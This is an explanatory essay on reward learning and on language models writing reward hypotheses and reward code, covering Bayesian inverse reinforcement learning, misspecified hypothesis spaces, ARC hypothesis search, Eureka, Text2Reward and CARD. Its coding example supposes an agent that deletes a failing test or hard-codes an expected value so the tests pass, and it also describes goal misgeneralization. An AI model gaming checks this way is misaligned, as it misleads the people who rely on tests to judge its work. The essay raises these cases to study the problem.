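# Reward Hypotheses Written by Language Models

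## Why learning a goal requires a set of candidate goals

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from how they act or the feedback they give. It usually produces a reward function, a rule that scores states, actions or outputs by how good they are, which engineers then train or program a system to maximise. For chess the rule is simple, a point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody has such a simple rule for a household robot or a coding assistant, and the rules that designers write by hand for these tasks often reward something they did not intend. To learn the rule instead, a system compares candidate answers to what the person wants, called reward hypotheses, and favours the ones that fit the evidence. Designers have mostly supplied these candidates by hand, as a fixed family of formulas. More recently, researchers have had language models write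 them as program code, grading criteria, principles or plain sentences.

### From behaviour to goal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) addressed the basic problem of finding the reward function behind behaviour that is already optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and learns behaviour by trial and error.

People are rarely optimal, so later methods assume only that better actions are more likely. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the probability that an expert takes an action grows exponentially with the action's value under the candidate reward, and one parameter sets how reliable the expert is. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a general form of this idea, in which a demonstration, a comparison between two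 outputs or a physical correction all count as a choice from a set of options. For each candidate goal, the learner computes how likely someone with that goal would be to make that choice.

Learning a goal from demonstrations rarely gives a single answer. A reward function that gives every state zero makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir also describe a less trivial case, a small world in which the expert keeps returning to one state. The best action there leads back to the same state 40 per cent of the time and to each of two others 30 per cent of the time. The expert may be seeking any of the three states, and the recorded moves would look the same.

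Training a system directly on rewards runs into the same ambiguity. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal there, even though the feedback in training was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

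Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour outside it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this condition "goal-environment ambiguity", and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares the resulting problem with the difficulty of identifying a reward from behaviour. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which of the two goals a neural network learns depends on the model's built-in biases and on accidents such as its random starting values. A learner with an explicit set of candidates can at least keep both "get the coin" and "go to that spot" under consideration until an observation distinguishes them.

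Programming offers a more everyday case. A customer reports that an online shop computes the wrong total when an order contains a refunded item, and one automated test fails for that reason. A coding agent watches a person repair the program. The person changes one line inside the function that adds up the prices, runs the tests, sees them all pass, and stops. At least four goals fit:

- make all the tests pass;
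- fix the reported bug;
- fix the bug without changing the public interface, meaning the function names and arguments on which other programs rely;
- fix the bug with the smallest possible edit.

These goals can lead to different behavior on the next job. An agent whose only goal is passing tests may delete the failing one, or write code that returns the expected number for just the one order in the test. An agent whose goal is the smallest edit may drop an argument from a function because that takes fewer keystrokes, and so break every program that calls it. If a test is wrong, a correct fix for the bug leaves it failing.

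### Bayes' rule and the goal that nobody listed

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for weighing such candidates. Let H be the hypothesis space, the set of reward hypotheses that a learner is able to consider. For one hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′)

where the sum runs over every h′ in H. P(h), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with that goal would have produced these data. The sum underneath rescales the results so that they add up to one.

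If a learner gives each of the four coding goals a prior of 25 per cent, and the one-line repair is equally probable under all of them, the posterior is also 25 per cent each. Suppose the person then repairs a second bug and writes twelve lines to keep a function's arguments unchanged, although changing them would have taken two. This choice has probability 0.9 for someone who wants the interface intact, 0.5 for someone who cares only about the tests or only about the bug, and 0.1 for someone who wants the smallest edit. The interface goal rises to 45 per cent, the smallest edit falls to 5, and the other two stay at 25.

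The person may have a goal outside the list, such as fixing the bug while leaving the program's log lines exactly as they are, because the accounts department reads them with a script. A goal that is not in H effectively has a prior of zero, so the numerator, P(D | h) × 0, is zero however well the goal predicts the data. That zero becomes the prior for the next observation, so observing more repairs never raises the goal's probability.

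*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. For a learner of goals, this means the goal actually wanted is missing from the hypothesis space. Such a learner generally still settles on one of its candidates. Suppose two wrong candidates have equal priors, and one gives each observation a probability of 0.2 while the other gives it 0.1. After ten observations the likelihoods are 0.2¹⁰ and 0.1¹⁰, a ratio of 2¹⁰, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the learner holds the first candidate with 99.9 per cent confidence.

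The favourite still fits the data very badly. It gives the ten observations a joint probability of about one in ten million. A goal that gave each observation a probability of 0.9 would give them a joint probability of about 0.35, more than three million times as high. The posterior doesn't reflect this gap because it is normalised over only the listed candidates. If the designers had included the missing goal with a prior of one in a million, it would be about seven times as probable as the favourite after the same ten observations.

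If the true goal is missing from the candidates, more data of the same kind does not fix the problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when the true process lies outside the prior's support, the posterior concentrates on the nearest process inside it. The nearest process is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse a model predicts the data than the true process does. Jewson notes that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as the sample grows, whereas more data generally does not reduce the effect of a misspecified model. When the candidates are goals, the nearest one is the one that best predicts what the person did in the cases seen so far, and it may still recommend something the person would hate in the next case.

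Confidence can even appear where the candidates are equally wrong, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains. For example, a learner might consider only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time or that it lands heads 20 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. In over a third of runs of a hundred tosses, one side leads by ten or more, which puts the odds for one hypothesis at a million to one or higher.

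### A robot arm without the right feature

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied the problem with people and a real robot arm. The arm carries a cup from one place to another while a person stands beside it and may push it. The robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as the distance from the table or the angle of the cup. When the person pushes the arm, its path changes, and the usual learning rule shifts the weights in the direction the features changed.

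In the paper's opening example, a woman pushes the robot's arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also changes the distance from the table, so the robot concludes that she wants the cup nearer the table and moves it there.

The authors propose that robots learn conservatively. For each push, the robot works out the least effortful push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup a little is an expensive way to get a lower cup, and the person probably meant something else. In symbols, the robot estimates

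β = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where u is the actual push, u* the cheapest equivalent and k the number of dimensions in which the robot can act. The closer the two efforts, the higher the β. The robot turns β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it has, and scales the update accordingly, from a full update when that is certain down to none at all.

To calibrate the estimate, the researchers asked twelve people to push the arm once per run to correct a particular feature, while the robot followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. They then ran the inference on the recordings with different features available to the robot. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct missing features still changed the known ones appreciably, which is how the usual rule leads the robot to learn the wrong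 thing.

In a user study, twelve participants, ten of them from technical backgrounds, used both the ordinary rule and the conservative one, in random order, on four cup-carrying tasks. The arm carried the cup too high above the table in two tasks and gripped it at the wrong angle in the other two. Within each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The conservative rule kept the arm significantly closer to the desired path when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), and the two rules did equally well when it had the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the conservative rule but rated the two rules alike on whether the robot had done the task as they wanted.

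This is a small study, and its designers chose which feature to hide, so it doesn't show how often people at home would correct a robot for reasons it has no hypothesis about. It measures the damage avoided. The conservative robot doesn't draw a false conclusion from the woman's push, but it still has no hypothesis about distance from people and will come just as close next time. The authors acknowledge that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature. In a follow-up article, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) add that a richer hypothesis space makes the problem harder to notice, because some wrong hypothesis will then explain an unforeseen correction fairly well, and the remaining mismatch will look like noise.

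Even with the right goal on its list, a robot can infer the wrong one if it misjudges which options a person considered. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she noticed. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy wrapping and fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, the robot's prior included the true reward, but the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The person therefore demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot formed a badly wrong belief. The coding agent can make the same mistake. If the person kept the interface unchanged because they had no permission to edit it, the twelve careful lines are not evidence of a preference.

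### Three forms of the enumeration problem

This inference assumes the candidate goals are specified before the first observation. In open-ended tasks, nobody can list them all in advance, which is called the enumeration problem. The problem takes three forms, and a solution to one may not help with another.

Sometimes there are too many possible goals to consider them all. This need not be a problem in a small artificial world. Ramachandran and Amir represent a reward as one number per state, can put a prior over every such set of numbers within bounds, and draw samples from the posterior. Their experiments used worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. No reward within the bounds has a prior of zero, so no goal that scores states in this way is missing. But the method needs a list of states, and no one has one for a large body of code. Even forty independent yes-or-no preferences about a repair, such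 as keeping the interface, adding no new libraries, and leaving the comments alone, combine into more than a trillion goals. However, the designers know all the preferences that make up these goals, so better search or more computing power helps.

Neither helps with a relevant feature that nobody thought of. If log lines are not among the forty features, none of those trillion combinations covers the accounts department's script. In their 2020 article, Bobu and colleagues give the example of a user who tries to get a robot to handle fragile things with care when the robot has no model of fragility. They consider starting with a more complex space of objectives or enlarging the space as data come in, but find both unsatisfactory because a complex model may still leave something out, and a model that designers keep refitting may overfit the latest correction. The missing feature has to come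 from a source of ideas outside the existing list.

The goal may also not exist yet when the list of candidates is written, or it may change later. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", settles on a vanilla cake for twelve, and rules out dairy only after being asked a question. The paper therefore drops the usual assumption that the goal is fixed and comes from a predefined set. Similarly, in programming, a person may see the one-line fix and only then decide that refunds should never have been in that function, a goal that even a careful initial list would have missed.

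A change of mind can mislead the learner even when both the old goal and the new one are on its list. Ramachandran and Amir assume an expert who pursues one reward and never changes how they act. Suppose a person switches from one listed goal to another after ten observations, each of which correctly favoured the old goal by two to one. A learner that started with even odds now holds odds of 1,024 to 1 against the new goal, and needs ten equally strong observations in its favour to get back to even.

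## Generating hypotheses instead of listing them

A language model can write candidate goals after the evidence has arrived, so nobody has to list them beforehand. An engineer shows the model some observations, asks what rule or goal could explain them, and samples many answers. The proposal distribution q(h | data) is the probability that the model answers with hypothesis h when these data are in its prompt. It also depends on the model, the wording of the request and the sampling settings. For the person repairing the online shop, q might be 30 per cent for "fix the reported bug" and one in ten thousand for a sentence about the accounts department's log lines.

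A high q doesn't mean that a hypothesis is probably right. The model may write "make all the tests pass" simply because programmers often write it, so a second step scores the sampled hypotheses against the evidence. Researchers developed this two-step scheme mostly on number patterns and grid puzzles, where they can check answers against a known rule. The scheme can also be applied to goals if the score measures how likely the person's actions would be if they had a given goal.

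### Bayesian reasoning over sentences

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a system that plays the Number Game. A player sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rates how likely other numbers are to belong to it. The usual Bayesian model of the game starts from a list of candidate concepts. The list in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) contains rules such as "even numbers" and "primes", plus all 5,050 intervals between 1 and 100. Ellis's system instead generates candidates with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code. Given the example numbers, Codex completes an English description of the concept, up to about a hundred times.

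Each sentence then needs a prior. One version uses the probability that a small open language model gives the sentence, so natural descriptions get higher priors than odd ones. Another converts the sentence into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and learns from human ratings how to weigh them.

For the likelihood, Codex translates the sentence into a Python program, and the system runs the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 to see which ones belong. The probability of an example X is then

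P(X | h) = (1 − ε) × [X ∈ h] / |h| + ε / 100

where [X ∈ h] is 1 if the number belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't, |h| is the number of members, and ε is a small chance that the example is just a random number. Small concepts that contain the examples score higher than large ones. After the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two", with seven members up to 100, beats "even numbers", with fifty, by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to one. The prior has to hold this preference in check. After the single example 16, the concept "97 and 16" has a likelihood of one half, far above any sensible rule, and only its oddness counts against it.

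To judge a new number, an ideal learner would add up the posterior probabilities of all the concepts that contain it. There are infinitely many sentences, so Ellis's system adds up only the sampled ones. It weights each sentence by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total for the sample. Standard importance sampling would also divide each weight by q(h | data), the probability that the model writes that sentence, so that sentences the model writes often don't gain extra influence. That probability wasn't available for the strongest models of 2023, so Ellis removed duplicates instead. The finite sum is a good approximation if the sampled sentences hold most of the posterior probability.

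A sentence that Codex never writes gets a weight of zero, however well it fits the examples. Suppose the sample for 16, 8, 2 and 64 contains "powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers up to 64", with equal priors and ε close to zero. "Powers of two" gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the system gives 24 a chance of about 0.05 per cent of belonging. If "powers of two" is missing from the sample, the other two sentences share all the weight. Both include 24, so the system gives it a 100 per cent chance.

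A goal left off a fixed list always has zero probability, but generating hypotheses lets a later draw add a missing one. In a second experiment, Ellis drew new sentences after every batch of examples and scored every sentence drawn so far against all the examples so far, giving older examples less weight. A sentence drawn late can therefore immediately become the highest-scoring one.

With 50 to 100 sampled sentences, the system came close to the average ratings of the eight people in the Number Game data. The fit was poor when Codex wrote concepts without seeing the numbers. The second experiment used data from 1,596 people who had learned 112 logical concepts by guessing which coloured shapes fitted an invented word and getting feedback. With 100 proposals per batch, the system explained 81 per cent of the variance in their answers. It fitted the answers somewhat better than a conventional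 program that combined 28 hand-picked logical building blocks and took about a billion search steps. The system needed the learned prior to do this well, because the off-the-shelf prior was more sensitive to a sentence's wording than to its meaning.

Ellis then added two concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen new participants learned both quickly, and so did the system. The conventional program learned neither, because no combination of its 28 blocks expresses them, although English can. The person who chose the blocks hadn't thought of comparing how common colours are, much as the robot's designers in Bobu and colleagues' example hadn't included a feature for distance from people.

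### Writing a rule, then a program

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, applied a similar idea to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the left grid turns into the right one and do the same to a new grid. Their system uses GPT-4 throughout:

1. GPT-4 reads the example grids as text and writes 64 candidate rules in English.
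2. To save money, GPT-4 summarises the 64 rules into 8. In another version, a person picks out a correct rule if there is one.
3. GPT-4 writes eight Python programs for each remaining rule.
4. The system runs the programs on the examples. If none reproduces them all, GPT-4 sees the errors and revises the programs, up to three times.

The program that reproduces the most examples then produces the answer for the new grid. Wang and colleagues point out that this also approximates importance sampling, as long as programs that fit the examples are rarely wrong. That held on ARC, where they saw only one program pass every example and then fail the test.

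They compared several versions on 100 puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the new grid directly | 17 |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs, with no English rules | 23 |
| GPT-4 writes rules and summarises them | 30 |
| A person picks a correct rule from GPT-4's 64 | 33 |
| People write the rules | 45 |

English rules and programs each helped on a collection of list puzzles, where the full method solved 69 per cent, programs alone solved 59 per cent and direct prediction solved 31 per cent. Rules did not improve results on a set of text-editing tasks, where programs alone already solved 94.3 per cent.

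GPT-4 could fail either to find a correct rule or to turn one into a program. Human readers found a correct rule among its 64 candidates for only 49 of the 100 puzzles, and the system produced working programs for 33 of those. Some summaries dropped the correct rule, and others became vague. One described expanding a shape "according to the specified pattern", although GPT-4 still wrote a correct program from it. GPT-4 could also misinterpret a rule that a person would understand. In one puzzle, the human-written rule mentioned a "color pattern" on the left, which GPT-4 took to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own rule for the same puzzle described a 3x3 coloured square and led to a correct program.

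### Proposing a rule and applying it

Even when given human-written rules, GPT-4 solved only 19 per cent of the ARC puzzles if it had to apply the rules itself, without writing a program. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied this weakness on four kinds of task. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules at a time, and an interpreter, an ordinary program that executes a rule exactly, scored them on the examples. GPT-4 then saw where the best rule had failed and proposed again, for up to three rounds.

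The combination worked well on three of the four. One was MiniSCAN, where a solver learns from 14 examples to translate invented commands into sequences of actions. GPT-4 completely solved none of the MiniSCAN problems when it predicted the answers directly, but 85 per cent when the interpreter applied its rules. On small ARC-like grids, however, the method got 18.7 per cent of individual answers right, against 33.1 per cent for direct prediction.

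The researchers then replaced the interpreter with GPT-4 and asked it to apply the same rules, which it had written itself. On MiniSCAN, the share of problems solved completely fell from over 80 per cent to almost zero.

GPT-4's performance fell substantially when the researchers corrupted one of eight examples. People also did worse with corrupted examples, but their relative drop was smaller. When a rule failed, GPT-4 usually patched it with an exception and rarely started over. For example, one rule removed every 2 from a list, and the next version removed the 6 if there was one and the 2 otherwise. If the first guess was entirely wrong, patching didn't fix it.

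GPT-4's rules also differed from the ones people wrote. In one grid puzzle, people described yellow blocks that drop and complete a row, which then disappears, as in Tetris, while GPT-4 listed conditions on single cells and their neighbours.

### What changed after 2023

These results describe GPT-4 and Codex in 2023. Developers first increased the number of samples. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes having GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per ARC puzzle and selecting among them by their fit to the examples. Together with several other improvements, this gave 50 per cent on the public test set. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on the puzzles, reported in 2024 that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 14 per cent of another test set on its own, and 53.6 per cent when the engineer Jeremy Berman used it to generate many Python programs and improve the best ones.

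For the harder second version of ARC, Berman kept the method but replaced Python with English. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains that many of the new transformations would need unwieldy, brittle code. English rules only work if a model can follow them reliably, and Berman told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that by 2025 models were strong enough to reason about and verify such descriptions.

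Controlled tests suggest that the newer models apply their rules much better, at least in text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 simpler puzzles in the style of ARC, and asked each model for a rule along with its answer. In over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, the answer followed the stated rule, whether or not it was correct. With images instead of text, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but drew the correct grid for only 29 per cent.

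In the same study, about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers to the text puzzles came with a rule that the puzzle's designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. For people the figure was about 7 per cent, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19 per cent of the human rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encoded each colour, and removed the first two. It fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models matched human accuracy on a task with logical concepts, but warns that accuracy alone doesn't establish that they had found the rule people find.

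Other work shows that neither step is yet reliable in general. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to discover the rules of modified games. Most models got more than 90 per cent of the ordinary rules right. On one hidden exception in a chess variant, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 per cent, while models that reason at length before answering scored below 25 per cent.

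*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses a text game in which the player must infer from earlier episodes which weapon defeats which guardian, and then get that weapon. People outperformed the strongest model by 30 per cent at stating the hidden rule and by 13 per cent at acting efficiently. The study had only seven human participants, and the models tested included smaller versions such as GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini chose the right item or procedure more often when the researchers asked for it directly than when it had to carry out the steps.

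Some failures persist even when the model doesn't have to find the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, a procedure for checking whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. This improved its answers on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer.

Researchers have also developed the scoring step. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) samples whole statistical models from a language model and weights each by its prior probability and its fit to the data. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) keeps ten English hypotheses at once, reweights them as data come in, and replaces the weak ones with revised copies of the strong ones. One task was to discover that a label depends on whether the sum of the digits is even. Five runs of an older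 method always included at least one that got every test item right, but an equal-weight vote among them averaged only 67.2 per cent because wrong rules outvoted right ones. Weighting by fit brought the new method to 100 per cent.

This method never calculates the prior probability of a sentence. The prior only influences which sentences the language model writes first. The tasks were small and artificial, and the experiments used one model, Llama-3-70B.

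### Expressible, likely and kept hypotheses

Claims about what such a system "can consider" may refer to three different sets:

- The expressible hypotheses are all the sentences or programs that the language allows. In English or Python there are infinitely many.
- The likely hypotheses are those that the model will probably write within the number of samples someone is willing to pay for.
- The kept hypotheses are the sampled ones that remain after filtering and scoring, and only these affect what the system does.

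Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how far the sets can differ. People had been able to write English rules for the puzzles, GPT-4 wrote a correct rule for 49 of the 100, and the automatic system solved 30. Even if English can describe any goal, that shows only that every goal is an expressible hypothesis, not that a language model can entertain it.

The hypotheses likely to appear depend on the number of samples as well as the model. If the draws are independent, a hypothesis with probability q per draw has a 1 − (1 − q)ˢ chance of appearing at least once in S samples. With 100 samples, a hypothesis with a q of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing, and one with a q of 0.01% has a 1% chance. With 8,000 samples, the rarer hypothesis has a 55% chance.

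### The case that generation solves the enumeration problem

Applied to goals, the argument runs as follows:

- Premise 1: some sentence or program states the goal that matters.
- Premise 2: the model writes that sentence or program within the sampling budget.
- Premise 3: the scoring step then prefers it to the other candidates.

If all three hold, the system finds the goal although nobody listed it in advance.

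Premise 1 would be false if people want something they recognise when they see it but no description captures. Ellis restricted the system to abstract concepts, such as "prime numbers less than 30", and excluded perceptual ones, such as "dog" or "chewing". Premise 1 would also be false if every accurate statement of the goal were too long to use, or if the words meant one thing to the person and another to the program that carries them out, as "color pattern" did. No sentence can correctly state a goal the person hasn't formed yet, such as which cake the shopper wanted before anyone asked about dairy.

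Premise 2 would be false if q for the right goal were so small that any practical number of samples would probably miss it. Researchers measure a related quantity, coverage, which is the share of evidence-consistent hypotheses that a proposer produces. Extra samples would add little if the model kept rewording the same few ideas, or if each revision only patched the first guess, as GPT-4's revisions did. The premise could also be false because the prompt leaves something out. Nothing in the one-line repair points to the accounts department, so a model that sees only the code would have no particular reason to mention it.

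Premise 3 could be false in several ways. For example, the right goal and a wrong one may predict the evidence equally well. Their relative probability then depends only on the prior, unless someone finds a further test on which they differ. A prior taken from a language model favours ordinary sentences. If it makes "fix the reported bug" a thousand times as probable as the sentence about log lines, and both explain the repair equally well, the posterior odds are also a thousand to one in favour of "fix the reported bug".

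ARC's examples were nearly always enough to rule out wrong programs, and Zheng and colleagues built their game so that the episodes together determine the rule. But someone repairing a program during ordinary work doesn't choose the repairs to rule out other explanations.

The scoring step may also apply a hypothesis wrongly, and so score a correct sentence as if it were a faulty program. It may also rely on a false assumption about the person. If Freedman and colleagues' robot had sampled "she wants the most peanuts for her money", it would still have lowered that sentence's score, because it assumed that the shopper had seen the cheaper pack.

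## Reward code written for a goal that is already stated

Most work on reward functions written by language models starts from a goal that someone has already put into words, such as making a four-legged robot run forward as fast as possible. The language model writes a program that scores the robot's behaviour. A learning algorithm then trains a policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, to earn a high score. Giving a point only for finishing the task rarely works. An untrained robot hand will almost never unscrew a bottle cap by accident, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, for example for moving the fingers towards the cap.

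### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed this work to GPT-4. They cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent thought their own rewards suboptimal. Their formal version of the task comes from a 2010 definition by Singh and others. A reward design problem has four parts:

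- M, a world with its possible states, the actions available in it and the way actions change states;
- 𝓡, the space of reward functions;
- A, a learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy;
- F, the fitness function, which gives any finished policy a single number.

The designer looks for the reward function whose policy is fittest:

R* = argmax F(A(R)), over all R in 𝓡

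F defines success but is often a poor signal to learn from. When a robot arm must open a cabinet, F is 1 if the door is open past a set point and 0 otherwise. For the running robot, F is the distance gained since the last step. The benchmarks supplied these functions, and the search can get a value of F only by submitting a finished policy.

GPT-4's prompt contains a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, which a script cuts down to the parts that define the state and action variables. The rest of the prompt is general advice, such as returning each term of the reward separately, and an instruction not to use any input that the environment doesn't already define. A reward for Bobu and colleagues' cup-carrying arm could therefore depend on the distance from people only if a programmer had put people in the simulator.

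The search then runs in a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. In every environment, at least one function in the first batch ran without errors.
2. The system trains a policy on each working function and scores the policies with F.
3. It picks the function with the fittest policy and summarises that policy's training in text, giving the value of F and of every reward term at regular checkpoints.
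4. GPT-4 reads the best function, the summary and some advice on interpreting it, and writes 16 revised functions. If a term hardly changed during training, for instance, the advice is to rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.

Each search lasts five iterations, and the researchers ran five separate searches per task, which comes to as many as 400 candidate functions.

One of the functions they print is for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation. With plainer names and without the array handling, it comes down to this:

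```
turned   = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
close    = exp(-10 * distance_to_nearest_fingertip)
too_fast = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
reward   = 0.5 * turned + 0.3 * close - 0.2 * too_fast
```

The first term is 1 when the object has the right orientation and shrinks as the error grows. The second does the same for the gap between the object and the nearest fingertip. GPT-4 revised its first draft to get this version. The draft added the raw distance as a reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away from the object.

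GPT-4 named the third term a penalty on angular velocity, but its exponential form makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster. The penalty is 0.12 points at a spin of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5. Nobody trying to discourage fast spinning would write the term this way. The search does not select against such a term as long as the policy scores well on F.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka did at least as well on all nine from one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks from another. These 24 tasks are the 83 per cent that the paper's abstract describes as outperforming human experts. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a scale normalised to the expert rewards. Ma and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for the expert rewards, which favoured the experts,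 but Eureka had the advantage of choosing its functions from hundreds of candidates using the same F used to judge the final result.

Revising the functions improved the results. Two rounds of 16 functions did better than 32 sampled at once, and removing the term-by-term summary lowered the average normalised score on the first benchmark by 28.6 per cent. All these results are from the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

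### Text2Reward

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a much shorter description of the environment. The description consists of a few Python classes for the robot and the objects, with the type of each variable and a comment explaining it. The prompt also lists useful functions, such as one that computes the distances between sets of points.

In the zero-shot version, GPT-4 writes the reward from this description and the instruction alone. In the few-shot version, it also sees an example, which the system finds by comparing the new instruction with those in a library of earlier instructions and their working reward code. The few-shot version uses only one example because prompt length is limited. The researchers removed the expert's solution to the current task from the library.

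Policies trained on this code did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. On a door-opening task, the few-shot code beat the expert's partly because it left out the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. The policy learned faster and finished the task in a slightly different way. This may not be an improvement if the user wanted a steady door, and the success rate evidently didn't measure steadiness.

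After training, a user can watch a video of the robot and comment in ordinary language, and GPT-4 revises the reward code. When the researchers asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay with the wrong side up. The instruction hadn't specified a side, and a comment about which way the torso should face fixed this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent, although starting from the weaker zero-shot code gave a smaller gain. The researchers made these comments themselves, seeing only the video and the learning curve, as an ordinary user would.

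### Fewer training runs

Training a policy for every candidate reward function takes a lot of compute. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that writes one function at a time and checks each revision before training on it.

The check uses recordings of earlier attempts at the task, some of which succeeded. A sensible reward function should give the successful attempts a higher score than the failures. Because attempts usually end as soon as they succeed, CARD compares the average reward per step and not the total. Suppose a success takes 20 steps at 0.5 points each and a failure drags on for 200 steps at 0.1. The failure has the higher total, 20 points against 10, but the success has the higher average. In the strict form of the check, the worst success must score above the best failure:

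min over successes of (average reward) > max over failures of (average reward)

CARD accepts a reward function if it puts enough of the attempts in the right order. If the function fails this test, CARD skips the training and shows GPT-4 where the order went wrong. If it passes, CARD trains a policy and reports on the training and on individual attempts.

With two revisions, CARD queries GPT-4 three times and trains on at most three reward functions, while a single Eureka search trains on up to 80. Sun and colleagues counted about 14,000 tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task for CARD and 663,000 for Eureka. CARD matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks. A third round of revision made performance considerably worse on two tasks.

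They also trace the revisions on a task in which the robot unlocks a door. The first revision had no effect. In the second, GPT-4 added a reward of 10 points for having the object within a small distance of the goal position while the gripper is partly closed. The code reads the goal position directly from the environment. The success rate then rose sharply.

CARD doesn't need Eureka's fitness function, but it needs a record of which attempts succeeded. Two reward functions that both rank successes above failures pass the check equally well, even if one gives higher rewards to attempts that scrape the door.

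### Training towards a goal and finding out the goal

Eureka, Text2Reward and CARD all search for a reward that trains a policy well, given a goal that someone fixed before the model writes anything. Later systems mostly do the same. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the model that writes the candidate rewards receives the task objective and a description of the system. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches through a tree of revisions and prompts the model for a function with a higher task score.

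In Bayesian goal learning, the candidates are possible goals and the evidence is what a person did. Eureka's formula, F(A(R)), has no term for a person's behavior and measures how well a candidate serves a goal that F already defines. So although a language model wrote Eureka's reward functions, they aren't reward hypotheses in the sense used here.

Suppose engineers ran such a search for the online shop's coding agent, with the share of passing tests as F. The model might propose a reward for each passing test, the same reward with a bonus for running the tests often, and a third version that deducts points for changing a function's arguments. The search would select the third only if it led to more passing tests. The person's twelve-line repair, which was evidence of the interface goal, would not affect the choice.

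Eureka's results show that the code of a shaped reward reveals little about the goal. Ma and colleagues measured how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with expert rewards on the same tasks. Most correlated only weakly, and a few correlated negatively but still did much better than the expert rewards on F. Two negatively correlated rewards would seem to express different goals, but training on either can achieve the same one.

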